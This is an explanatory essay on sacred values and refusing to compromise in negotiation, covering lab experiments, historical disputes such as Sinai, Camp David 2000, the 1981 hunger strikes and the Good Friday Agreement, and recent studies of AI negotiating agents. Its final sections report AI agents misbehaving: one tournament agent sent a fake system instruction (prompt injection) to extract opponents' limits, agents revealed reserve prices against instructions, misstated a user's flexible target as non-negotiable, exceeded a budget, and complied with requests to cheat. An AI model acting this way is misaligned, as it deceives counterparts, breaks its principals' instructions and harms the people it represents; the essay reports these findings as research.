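Writing about principles also led students to rate their opponents as less likable (3.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3) and less credible (4.0, compared with 4.5), and to see the two sides' goals as less compatible. Again, this happened only when the outside options were strong. How strongly the students felt about the environment made no clear difference to any of these results.

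The impasse rates rest on only about eight failed talks among roughly 100 pairs, five of them in the group with strong outside options and an essay on principles. Two or three more agreements in that group could have erased the finding. The researchers also compared whole pairs, so their results don't show what one party gains by treating an issue as sacred when the other does not.

### Did the forest have a price?

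Tenbrunsel and colleagues call an issue "pseudo-sacred" if people refuse to trade it under some conditions but not others. They think their results fit this description because the students seem to have stood on principle only when they had a strong outside option. If the forest had been truly sacred, they argue, a weak outside option shouldn't have made a difference.

The exercise encouraged this result. On its scoring sheet, the tribe lost 800 points for each grove the company clear-cut and gained 400 for each educational facility, so two facilities made up for one grove. A sacred value is supposed to rule out such trades. The essay may have made students think about principles, but it couldn't make the forest sacred to them.

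A person who cared only about the trees could also have behaved this way. With a weak outside option, the tribe had a 75% chance of losing all four groves in court, or three on average, so someone trying to save as many trees as possible should accept a deal that sacrifices two. With a strong outside option, the tribe would lose one grove on average, so the same person should refuse it. Accepting the deal would mean giving up some sacred trees to save others, which is a tragic trade rather than a taboo one. Tenbrunsel and colleagues accept that a bad outside option may threaten a sacred value more than a concession does.

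Other evidence shows that refusals that seem absolute can be flexible. Tetlock (2003) concluded that people often accept a taboo trade once it is described as routine or tragic. Scientific American gives the example of organ sales, which people tolerate better when told they are the only way to save lives. Tenbrunsel and colleagues cite experiments by Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner, in which people became more willing to trade a sacred value after trying to think of cases where the benefits would outweigh the harm. They also minded a violation less when it was unlikely.

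Scarcity also forces some flexibility. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) points out that most research on the subject has involved low stakes, and argues that deference to sacred values must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody has unlimited resources for every sacred cause. For example, a country that calls human life priceless still has to decide how much to spend on hospitals.

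Gibson, in *Making Sense of the Sacred*, notes that some writers go further and suggest that almost all sacred values can be traded in some way. Sheikh and colleagues reply that people have burned themselves alive and risked their families' lives for a nation, a god or democracy. Both sides can find examples, but we can infer little from martyrs about how many of the people who answer "never" in a survey would hold to it. The 14% of Iranians who held nuclear energy sacred and the roughly 80% of refugees who held the right of return sacred probably include both people who would refuse any trade and people who would accept one.

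### Telling a sincere refusal from a bluff

A pseudo-sacred claim can be sincere. The Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management* says that people's resolve on sacred issues can waver whether or not they realize it. The house seller who would privately take $400,000 knows she is bluffing, but someone who swears never to sell a family farm may not realize they would sell until the bank threatens to take it. If people can't predict whether they will hold firm, their opponents will have trouble predicting it too.

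There is some evidence that self-reports are informative. In a 2012 brain-imaging study led by Gregory Berns, people first said whether any amount of money would get them to change their position on various statements, then had a chance to sell those positions for real money. What they said strongly predicted what they refused to sell. But a laboratory can't offer the sums that governments can, and the participants had no reason to exaggerate, because doing so wouldn't have brought them a better offer.

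None of the experiments above tested whether an opponent can tell a sincere refusal from a tactical one. In the forest negotiation, students who had been thinking about principles found their opponents less credible, which suggests that moral language made people suspicious. But the students rated their opponents only in general terms, and none of those opponents were known to be bluffing.

Offering money would be a natural way to test whether a side sincerely holds something sacred, but it is risky. Suppose a government says that a hilltop shrine isn't for sale at any price. A higher offer may buy the shrine if the government is bluffing, but if it is sincere, the backfire effect suggests that the offer will make the public angrier and the government less able to compromise. An angry response doesn't prove sincerity either, because a bluffer can fake anger.

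A symbolic concession is a safer first move. Atran and Axelrod's *Reframing Sacred Values* recommends showing respect, apologizing for what one sincerely regrets, and using the ambiguity in most sacred values to let people reinterpret them without renouncing them. A side that apologizes loses little if the other side turns out to be bluffing, and the reply may help show whether it is. A government that wanted money all along has less use for an apology and will probably steer the talks back to the price.

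Bluffers also take a risk. A seller who has called a shrine priceless can't easily accept $50 million for it without looking like a fraud to the buyer and to the people at home who believed the claim. So a false claim of sacredness works better for keeping an issue out of a negotiation than for getting a high price for it. A sincere absolutist may be happier with an apology than with the $50 million, even though the deal is much worse financially.

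## When has refusing to compromise on a sacred issue paid off?

Diplomatic history shows what people eventually get by refusing to compromise better than surveys do. The table compares four disputes in which at least one side declared something non-negotiable. The Temple Mount, which Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif, is the Jerusalem hilltop where the Jewish temples stood and the al-Aqsa mosque now stands.

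| | Sinai, 1977–79 | Camp David, 2000 | Hunger strikes, 1981 | Good Friday Agreement, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared non-negotiable | Egypt: the return of all of Sinai | Israel and the Palestinians: sovereignty over the Temple Mount | Irish republican prisoners: treatment as political prisoners. Britain: no political status | Republicans: a united Ireland. Unionists: staying in the United Kingdom |
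| Obtained | All of Sinai | No agreement | Most of the practical demands, but no official status | Both sides kept their aims, and a majority vote will decide |
| Cost | A near-collapse of the talks and little leverage on other issues | The chance of a settlement | Ten prisoners' lives | Decades of conflict before the deal |
| Likely reason | Israel wanted peace and security more than the land | Both sides wanted the same small place | Britain could change the rules without changing its principle | Both sides could accept a way of deciding later |

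### Every inch of Sinai

Israel captured Sinai from Egypt in 1967 and built settlements and air bases there. In November 1977 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, told the Israeli parliament that his country's soil was as holy as the valley where God spoke to Moses, and that he would not bargain over it. A month later Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, offered to return Sinai to Egyptian sovereignty but keep the settlements. So Sadat could have had most of what he wanted without holding out, and his refusal mattered mainly for the settlements and the bases.

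In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter brought both leaders to Camp David, his Maryland retreat, for 13 days. The State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, with notes drawn from diaries and memoirs, shows that the talks nearly failed. On September 12 Begin said his right hand would fall off before he agreed to dismantle a single settlement. Two days later Sadat said he would discuss when the settlers should leave, but not whether they should. On September 15 Sadat decided to go home, and Carter had to talk him into staying. He worried that if he signed an agreement with Carter and Begin didn't, his concessions would become the starting point for the next round.

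Sadat was much more flexible about everything else. He had opened with a harsh formal proposal, but he gave Carter three typed pages of concessions he was prepared to make. On September 16 he offered to accept United Nations troops in the settlement area, leave the settlements standing and give the settlers more time to leave.

Begin had vowed not to remove the settlers, so he promised to put the question to parliament and let its members vote as they liked. Sadat wrote to Carter that the agreement would be void if Israel refused to remove them, which left parliament with what Schelling called the "last clear chance" to save it. Parliament voted 84 to 19 for removal. In Putnam's two-level games, a legislature usually makes it harder for a leader to concede, but here it let Begin concede without personally breaking his word.

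*The Camp David Accords* (1978) gave Egypt full sovereignty over Sinai up to the international border, but Egypt could station no more than one division there, near the Suez Canal. Only UN forces and lightly armed police could be stationed in the strip beside Israel, and Egypt could use the former Israeli airfields only for civilian purposes. Egypt cared most about owning the land and Israel about keeping an army off it, so both could get what they most wanted. Israel had left by April 1982, except for the small beach area of Taba, which Egypt recovered in 1989 after arbitration.

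Sadat got far less on the West Bank and Jerusalem. On the last day, Carter told Israel's foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, that Sadat would be flexible about settlements if Israel was flexible about Jerusalem, according to *Memorandum of Conversation between US President Jimmy Carter and Israeli Foreign Minister* (Center for Israel Education, 2018). Israel didn't take up the offer. Instead, Sadat wrote Carter a letter demanding Arab sovereignty over Arab Jerusalem, and Begin wrote him one calling the city indivisible.

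The Arab League suspended Egypt over the peace treaty, and Islamist militants assassinated Sadat in 1981. Both were mainly consequences of making peace, and might have followed even if he had accepted a worse deal on Sinai. His firmness had a less visible downside. He needed so much from Begin on Sinai that he had little left to bargain with on behalf of the Palestinians, although nobody can say whether Begin would have given way on the West Bank whatever Sadat offered.

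### Jerusalem in 2000

In July 2000 President Bill Clinton invited Israel's prime minister, Ehud Barak, and the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, to Camp David. According to JCFA's *Jerusalem in International Diplomacy* (2001), Barak became the first Israeli prime minister to consider dividing Jerusalem again. But he would not give up sovereignty over the Temple Mount, and Arafat would not accept a state without it. The Americans suggested giving the Palestinians custody of the site while Israel kept sovereignty. Arafat refused, and the summit ended after two weeks. The parties also disagreed about borders and refugees, but according to The New Republic's *Thorny of Thornies*, the talks failed most dramatically over Jerusalem.

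People who took part in the 2000 Camp David summit disagree about why it failed. Clinton and his envoy Dennis Ross mostly blamed Arafat for turning down offers without making any of his own, and Ross concluded that Arafat couldn't bring himself to end the conflict. In 2001, Robert Malley, another member of Clinton's team, and his co-author Hussein Agha argued that Barak had broken earlier promises and never put his offers in writing, and that Arafat had come reluctantly and suspected a trap.

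Brookings' *Peace Hasn't Got a Prayer if Conflict Turns Religious* puts more weight on how both sides argued. Israel had previously justified changes to the 1967 border by citing its security or its settlers' needs, which negotiators could meet in several ways. Its case for sovereignty over the Temple Mount was entirely religious. These accounts could all be partly true. But if the main problem was Arafat's character or Barak's tactics, other leaders might have reached a deal, while a religious argument over the Temple Mount would have prevented almost any leaders from reaching one.

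On paper, the Palestinian refusal brought a better offer. In July, Israel was willing to give up about 91% of the West Bank. In December, Clinton proposed 94% to 96%, along with Palestinian sovereignty over the Haram al-Sharif. But by then the second Palestinian uprising had begun, Clinton had a month left in office, and Barak was about to lose an election, so the better offer was worth little because there was almost no time to turn it into a deal.

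The negotiators met again in January 2001 at Taba, Egypt, and seemed to make some progress on refugees. The Palestinians formally insisted that Israel accept moral and legal responsibility for displacing them in 1948. According to *Reframing Sacred Values*, they played this demand down once Israel showed willingness to express some responsibility and allow a limited, symbolic return of refugees. But the new American and Israeli leaders didn't want to continue their rivals' work. Over the next four years, the uprising killed roughly 3,000 Palestinians and 1,000 Israelis. An agreement at Camp David might have prevented these deaths, or extremists on both sides might have wrecked the agreement.

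### The hunger strikes of 1981

Irish republicans wanted to end British rule in Northern Ireland and unite it with the Republic of Ireland. Until 1976, Britain gave people convicted of paramilitary crimes a special status, much like that of prisoners of war. After it withdrew this status for new prisoners, many of them refused to wear prison uniforms and wrapped themselves in blankets. A hunger strike in 1980 ended without a settlement that satisfied them.

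On March 1, 1981, Bobby Sands, the Irish Republican Army (IRA) leader in the Maze prison, stopped eating. Other prisoners joined him at intervals, so that the government would face a series of deaths instead of a single deadline. Their five demands amounted to political status without using the words. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, insisted that their crimes were not political. Ten men starved to death before the strike ended on October 3, and three days later the government announced new rules.

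| What the prisoners demanded | What the government announced |
|---|---|
| To wear their own clothes | Granted |
| To do no prison work | Not granted, though they largely got this over the next few years |
| To mix freely with other prisoners | Granted between neighboring wings |
| A visit, a letter and a parcel every week | More visits |
| To regain the time off their sentences they had lost by protesting | Up to half |

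These terms were much closer to the prisoners' demands than to the original rules, but the strike had already collapsed. Families had begun asking doctors to save their sons once they lost consciousness, so the prisoners could no longer commit to dying. The end of the strike may also have made concessions easier for Thatcher. During the strike, any change would have looked like surrender, but afterwards the government could present it as prison reform. The government never recognized the men as political prisoners.

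The last six deaths may have won the prisoners little or no improvement in prison conditions. Richard O'Rawe, who had been the prisoners' spokesman, wrote in 2005 that the leaders inside the prison accepted a secret British offer in early July, after four deaths, but that republican leaders outside rejected it. Others involved deny his account.

The strike's biggest political gain was electoral success, which wasn't among the five demands. In April voters elected Sands to the British Parliament, and he died in May after 66 days without food. His victory encouraged Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing, to contest elections regularly, and in 1983 it won 13% of the vote in Northern Ireland. But the strike also worsened the conflict. About 60 other people died in political violence during those seven months, though some would probably have been killed without the strike.

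### Both sides keep their aims

Sinn Féin, which wanted a united Ireland, and unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom permanently, both accepted the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998. Neither side had to give up its aim, because the agreement set a rule for choosing between them. Northern Ireland would remain in the United Kingdom for as long as most of its people wished, and the British and Irish governments would have to bring about a united Ireland if majorities in the North and the Republic voted for one.

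Ireland and Britain changed their own claims to match. Ireland's constitution had described the whole island as national territory, and Irish voters replaced this with a wish to unite its people peacefully and by consent. Britain repealed a 1920 law that asserted its supreme authority over Ireland. People born in Northern Ireland could call themselves British, Irish or both. Unionist leaders could tell their voters that the union was safe, and republican leaders could tell theirs that they now had a peaceful way to end it.

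The rewording came with practical concessions. Both communities would share power in a new government, ministers from the North and South would work together, and most paramilitary prisoners would be free within two years. Without these concessions, republicans would have had little reason to accept a vote they were sure to lose for the time being.

An agreement in 1973 had already included power-sharing and a council linking North and South, but the IRA rejected it and a general strike by unionist workers brought it down in May 1974. Of the roughly 3,500 people who died in the conflict, more than 2,000 died after that. Seamus Mallon, a moderate nationalist politician, called the 1998 agreement "Sunningdale for slow learners", after the place where the parties had negotiated the earlier one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1973 agreement left out the paramilitaries, who could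 keep fighting whatever the other parties signed. Still, neither republicans nor hardline unionists got terms in 1998 that clearly justified another 24 years of conflict.

Careful wording didn't settle everything, either. The IRA didn't finish disarming until 2005, and the largest unionist party, which had opposed the agreement, refused to govern with Sinn Féin until 2007. An ambiguous promise can get leaders to sign, but they may have to argue over its meaning later. The same thing happened after Camp David in 1978. CIE's *Conversation between US President Jimmy Carter, US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* describes how Carter insisted for years that Begin had promised to freeze settlements for five years, while Begin denied it.

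### What leaders say they need to hear

In early 2007, the researchers Scott Atran, Robert Axelrod and Richard Davis asked Israeli and Palestinian leaders about trade-offs like those in the surveys on sacred values. *Reframing Sacred Values* reports that the leaders reacted much as the public did, except that they saw a symbolic concession only as a condition for starting serious talks.

Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return for refugees, and did so more firmly when the researchers added American aid for rebuilding. He said an apology would be important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had lost houses and land. The researchers asked Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, about a Palestinian state along the 1967 borders if all the major Palestinian factions recognized a Jewish state. He said "OK", but also wanted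 new Palestinian textbooks and a border that kept Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

The leaders gave up nothing by answering this way. Each had good reason to sound principled in front of foreign researchers, and the other side never met the conditions that would have tested their answers. But the answers suggest that recognition and practical terms have to be offered together, as they were in Northern Ireland.

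Israel's refusal to compromise also paid off in its negotiations with West Germany. Although Israel was desperately poor in 1951, it refused to discuss compensation for the property of murdered Jews until Germany publicly acknowledged their suffering. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did so that September, in a speech that *Reframing Sacred Values* calls half-hearted because he claimed that most Germans had opposed the crimes. The speech was still enough for Israel to negotiate, and the next year Germany agreed to pay it 3 billion marks. Because Israel had insisted on the acknowledgment first, it could accept the money without seeming to sell forgiveness.

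Negotiators can also reinterpret a demand that they have promised never to drop. During the Second World War the United States insisted on Japan's "unconditional surrender", while the Japanese insisted on keeping their emperor. The Americans let him keep his title and decided that this still counted as unconditional. Negotiators can also postpone a demand. David Ben-Gurion accepted a plan for a Jewish state without control of Jerusalem because he put statehood first. Some Hamas leaders have suggested a truce that they could renew indefinitely without recognizing Israel. They see this as consistent with their principles, but it does not reassure the many Israelis who fear that Hamas would use the truce to prepare for war.

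### Can anyone divide a holy place?

Trading land for peace worked in Sinai but failed in Jerusalem, and political scientists disagree about whether the places or the politics explain the difference. Ron Hassner argues in *Holy Places*, a summary of his research, that sacred sites can't be divided as other land can. He thinks believers share such places only where they matter least, at small local shrines. The Institute for Palestine Studies explains that by "non-fungible" he means that a community can exchange farmland or mineral deposits for something else of value, but not a mosque or a cemetery.

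In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), Stacie Goddard argues that an issue can become indivisible because of how politicians justify their claims. She says leaders choose whatever justification will win them support. Some justifications leave room to recognize the other side's claim, but others leave the leaders who use them unable to do so. She concludes that politicians made Ulster, in the north of Ireland, indivisible while competing for support over Irish self-rule. In comments quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), she adds that most of them weren't trying to start an endless conflict.

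The Good Friday Agreement supports Goddard, since new language and new rules eased a conflict that had looked permanent. The dispute over Jerusalem at the 2000 summit fits either theory. The Brookings account of the summit emphasizes framing, as Goddard does, but religious attachment to the Temple Mount is far older than the politicians involved. The political scientist Monica Toft has also objected that there is no reason to expect indivisibility to be easier to overcome just because people created it.

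In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, the anthropologist Richard Sosis agrees that sacred sites and objects are usually indivisible, because everyone knows where a temple or a prayer book begins and ends. But people's idea of a sacred land is vaguer and may not match any border on a map. Israeli governments had called Gaza eternally part of Israel since 1972, but Israel handed the government of Gaza to the Palestinians in the 1990s and removed its settlers in 2005. Sosis's distinction would help explain why an Israeli leader could give up the Sinai desert more easily than a hilltop in Jerusalem. But Sinai was also much less sacred to Israelis than Jerusalem, which may be enough to explain the difference.

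Rival groups can manage a holy place without dividing it. Hassner (2025), in *War on Sacred Grounds*, counts Jerusalem in 1967 as a successful compromise. After capturing the Old City, Israel left Muslim authorities in charge of the mosque compound, and Israel's chief rabbis told Jews not to enter it. In a 1978 letter, Sadat demanded Arab sovereignty over Arab Jerusalem, but he also proposed that each faith run its own holy places and that a joint council provide the city's essential services. But many people on both sides see sovereignty as all or nothing (Breger, 2021), so they may reject an arrangement that would change little about how they worship.

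Some leaders make a territory indivisible on purpose. Henripin (2014), in *Intractable Territorial Conflicts and the Strategic Social Construction of Indivisible National Homelands*, describes this as a way for governments to tie their own hands. A government teaches its people that a territory is part of the homeland, and can then say that the public would never forgive a retreat. But the tactic can leave no deal that both sides would accept. Henripin studied Chinese Communist Party newspapers from 1946 to 2013 and found that they repeatedly stirred up public feeling about Taiwan and Tibet but said very little about Outer Mongolia, which Beijing wanted just as much. Outer Mongolia was under Soviet protection, and public anger might have pushed China into a conflict with the Soviet Union that it had to avoid.

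### Beyond four famous cases

Four cases can't show how often refusing to compromise works, and these four aren't independent. Both Camp David summits involved Israel and Jerusalem, and the hunger strikes helped turn Sinn Féin into the party that signed the 1998 agreement. The judgment of each case also depends on when it is assessed. The hunger strikers had won nothing by October 3, 1981, but had won a good deal three days later. As with any case study, attributing gains to firmness is partly guesswork.

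Larger studies can at least show how often such disputes end in agreement. *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims* (Hensel and Mitchell, 2005) examined 191 claims in the Americas and Western Europe from 1816 to 2001. States were more likely to fight over territory they valued for intangible reasons, such as identity or sacred sites, but also much more likely to reach peaceful agreements over it. Perhaps governments try harder to settle the disputes they care most about. The sample leaves out the Middle East and South Asia, where many of the best-known conflicts over holy places have occurred.

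The evidence from civil wars is less hopeful. *Fighting with Faith* (Svensson, 2007) found that civil wars fought between 1989 and 2003 were significantly less likely to end in a negotiated settlement if the government or the rebels had made explicitly religious demands. Whether the two sides belonged to different religions made no difference. That fits Goddard's emphasis on how people justify their claims, although groups that make religious demands may also be harder to satisfy for other reasons. Religious differences did hinder outside mediators in a study of more than 700 mediation attempts between 1945 and 1995, according to a review by E-International Relations. Such differences may therefore make mediation harder without making an eventual settlement less likely.

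All these studies record whether the parties fought or settled, but not whether the side that refused to compromise got better terms, so they don't show whether Sadat's success was typical.

The person making the concession may matter as much as the issue. *Better to Trust in the Lord?*, a study by Zellman, Justwan and Fox of territorial disputes between states since the Cold War, found that highly religious governments were able to negotiate directly over religious issues that mattered to a broad public. Moderately religious governments tended to avoid settling such disputes at all. The study attributes this avoidance to their weaker religious credentials. Begin may have had a similar advantage in 1978. He had spent his career on the nationalist right, so it was harder for opponents to accuse him of not caring about the land when he let parliament give up Sinai.

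## Does toughness work when an AI does the bargaining?

People decided when to hold out and when to give way in all of those disputes, but AI agents now do some of this work. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Most agents in recent experiments are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, given written instructions to negotiate a deal for someone.

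AI agents could change how well toughness works. An AI counterpart may not take offense, so demands that would make a person walk out might carry no risk. People who negotiate through an agent also never have to make a harsh demand in person, which could change what they ask for. Much of the evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, so results from 2024 may not hold for current agents.

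### Competitive, desperate and kind agents

In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) had six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, play buyer and seller in 1,737 rounds of bargaining. The item cost the seller 40 units of an imaginary currency, the buyer was willing to pay up to 60, and they had ten turns to agree. The researchers gave most of the agents a persona to act out.

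| Persona | Average price as seller | Average price as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 55.96 | 46.38 |
| Cunning | 55.08 | 47.04 |
| Selfish | 51.57 | 49.04 |
| Desperate | 47.50 | 46.74 |
| None | 47.54 | 50.99 |
| Cooperative | 43.88 | 52.39 |
| Altruistic | 43.63 | 52.33 |

Competitive sellers made about 16 units above cost, roughly twice as much as sellers with no persona, without losing more deals. Draws, which included all failed talks, made up 4% of their rounds, compared with 9% for sellers with no persona. In the factory experiment with human buyers, the consistently tough seller lost 68% of her deals.

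Some of the opponents were weak bargainers, though. Gemini 1.5 Flash sold at an average of 40.07. Since it sometimes got more than 50, many of its other sales must have been at a loss. Desperate buyers, who begged and exaggerated their hardship, also did well, paying almost as little as competitive ones.

In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 disputes over a sports jersey bought online, in which the two sides had to settle a refund, negative reviews and an apology. More agreeable agents scored fewer points with all three models tested (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash). But in 248 conversations between people about the same dispute, no personality trait had a detectable effect on the score. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly reports that agreeableness lowered points in simulated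 negotiations, but that personality had little effect when real people took part.

A model told to be agreeable seems to give away things that a kind person would keep. These experiments therefore probably exaggerate how much negotiators lose by being nice and gain by being tough.

### Models that gave way too easily

Even without a persona, older models tended to bargain softly. In Qian, Zhu and colleagues' *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every color and privately valued most of the colors differently from the others. They made nine proposals in all and earned money for their gains. Two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then played the same games, as did a purpose-built statistical program.

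The program estimated what each color was worth to the other players and updated the estimate after every acceptance or refusal. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain, weighing its own profit against the chance of a refusal, as the house seller should. The other players refused many of its proposals, but groups of these programs still achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain. In the version with three colors, groups of GPT-4o agents reached 62% and groups of people 59%. The GPT-4o agents made cautious offers that left a lot for the other side, which usually accepted.

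A player who refused a deal in this game lost only a turn, so the program could refuse often. Each group also contained only one kind of player, so the study can't show how much the program would have taken from GPT-4o if the two had played each other.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found a more basic weakness in four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The models negotiated the price of a house, with a seller who would accept no less than $225,000 and a buyer who would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the full $10,000 between the two limits. Several of the models, when playing the seller, revealed their lowest price early, against instructions.

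The researchers then changed each side's outside option and time pressure. The median price was $226,300 when o4-mini's seller was in the stronger position and $235,000 when the buyer was, although a stronger seller should get a higher price. Toughness is safe for people mainly when they have a good outside option, so an agent that can't use one is unlikely to know when to hold out.

### A tournament of 180,000 negotiations

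In the largest test so far, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues' *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other over furniture prices, a rental contract and a job contract. The tournament produced 180,098 negotiations, all run on one language model that is now at least a year old. Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and force).

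Dominant agents got better terms than warm agents when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer deals. In the two contract negotiations, warm agents came out ahead once the researchers included the failed negotiations. Counting only completed deals would have made warmth look like a weakness, because warm agents earned fewer points per deal.

Dominant agents still claimed more value in negotiations over price alone, even with the failures included. In the contract negotiations, where agents could trade one issue against another, dominance had no clear effect on an agent's total points. Similarly, among people, a high opening offer seems to gain less when there is more than price to discuss.

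AI agents don't tolerate every hardline tactic. According to MIT Sloan, one contestant told an agent named "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value. A better design, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value". Across the tournament, warmth and dominance were compatible, and the researchers found no sign that more of one changed the effect of the other.

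Two other successful agents relied on something besides tone. "NegoMate", the overall winner, worked through its goals, the other side's likely priorities and its own walkaway point before each negotiation. "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their opening, middle and final offers and promising that it wouldn't see the answers. This trick, called prompt injection, revealed the other side's limit, and the agent then claimed more value than any other. Hüffmeier and colleagues found that human hardliners also gain most when they know the bargaining zone. But opponents gave Inject+Voss some of the worst ratings in the competition.

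The contestants wrote their own instructions, so those who wrote warm ones may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose setting warmth and dominance at chosen levels and varying each separately. They also warn that the same persona may behave differently on different models, so nobody yet knows whether the tournament's results would hold on a newer model.

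### Trading for 69 real people

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade real belongings for 69 of its employees (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what bargaining style. Claude agents then bargained on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, in the version of the market whose deals were carried out.

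One participant wanted to seem nice, since the other traders were coworkers. Another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." These instructions made little difference. Aggressive sellers were not reliably more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic put the advantage at around $1, which could be due to chance.

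That adjustment may remove too much, because a high asking price is itself a hardline tactic, and the one with the most evidence from human negotiations. But someone with better things to sell would also ask for more. The trial can't separate these explanations because participants chose their own instructions.

In two parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

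Other research suggests that a more capable agent gets better terms. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes experiments in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more. One agent with a $500 budget for an iPhone agreed to pay $900, so people can't count on an agent to stick to even a firm limit.

### Newer models with a demanding user

By 2026, the best models no longer missed many deals they could have made, but they differed in how much of the available gain they kept. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models against a simulated opponent whose limit, urgency and style were hidden from them. The strongest models nearly always agreed when a deal was possible. The test also included cases where no price suited both sides and a good agent should walk away. An agent that agreed to everything would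 fail all of these cases despite its perfect deal rate.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games. In some runs, each agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In others, one side's agent could consult its user, who also had to approve the final deal. Another language model played the user.

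Agents that could consult a user earned 13.7% more on average and bargained harder. The table shows how their behavior changed and how strongly each behavior correlated with higher payouts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Change with a user | Correlation with payout |
|---|---|---|
| Opening offers | More ambitious by 0.30 standard deviations | 0.39 |
| Concessions | Smaller by 0.37 standard deviations | 0.18 |
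| Presenting a user's flexible wish as a fixed limit | From 3% to 17% of runs | 0.08 |

AI agents that opened high tended to get better results, as people do, but those that falsely claimed they could not concede did hardly any better. One user described a target as strong but "not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable". Schelling would probably have expected this to fail, because the other side could not check the claim.

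The gain depended on what the user told the agent. It disappeared when the user only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you", and was 7% when the user gave guidance at the start and then left the agent alone. This fits the evidence that people with more difficult goals get better outcomes, but the user's power to reject a deal may also have helped.

The gain also depended on the game. It was 36% in a simple sale and 26% in a game about splitting $100, but close to zero in two games where players divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently. In a sale, most of what one side gains comes from the other, so if both sides had demanding users, much of the advantage would probably cancel out. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7% on average, which could be chance, so the effect isn't universal even among recent models.

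### Fairer offers and higher minimums

In 2018 Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch reported that people also made fairer offers through a simple computer agent than they did directly. This was true in the ultimatum game, where a greedy offer risks rejection. It was also true in the impunity game, where rejection doesn't reduce the proposer's payoff, so fear of rejection can't be the whole explanation.

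Separate experiments with other participants found that people using an agent were also less likely to accept unfair offers, and less likely to reach agreement with an unfair counterpart in a longer negotiation. If the same person is both more generous and less tolerant of unfairness when using an agent, they may give it a better opening offer to make and a higher minimum to accept. That would help two fair-minded people agree but cause more failed negotiations with hardliners.

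De Melo and colleagues think people rely more on norms such as fairness when they decide in advance. As support, they found that planning choices ahead made participants fairer even with no agent involved. Someone answering a low offer on the spot may think mostly about the money, while someone writing a rule for an agent has to consider what would be reasonable in general.

People may abandon this fairness after a bad negotiation. Johnathan Mell, Gale Lucas and colleagues reported in 2020 that people's approval of deceptive bargaining tactics depended on how their earlier negotiations had gone, and that an unpleasant negotiation with a computer agent could raise it. If hardline agents become common, the people who meet them may start asking their own agents to deceive.

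### Asking for profit without asking for a lie

A larger set of experiments found that people were more dishonest when they delegated to a machine. In 2025 Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, mostly using a game in which people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they gave a machine an exact rule for what to report after each roll, about three-quarters were honest. When they instructed the machine by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 12% to 16% were honest.

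The dial let people seek more money without explicitly asking for a lie. Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. Instructions for the model weren't consistently more dishonest than those for the human. But when told to cheat fully, models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were much more likely than human agents to comply. Explicitly prohibiting cheating made the models comply less often but usually didn't stop them.

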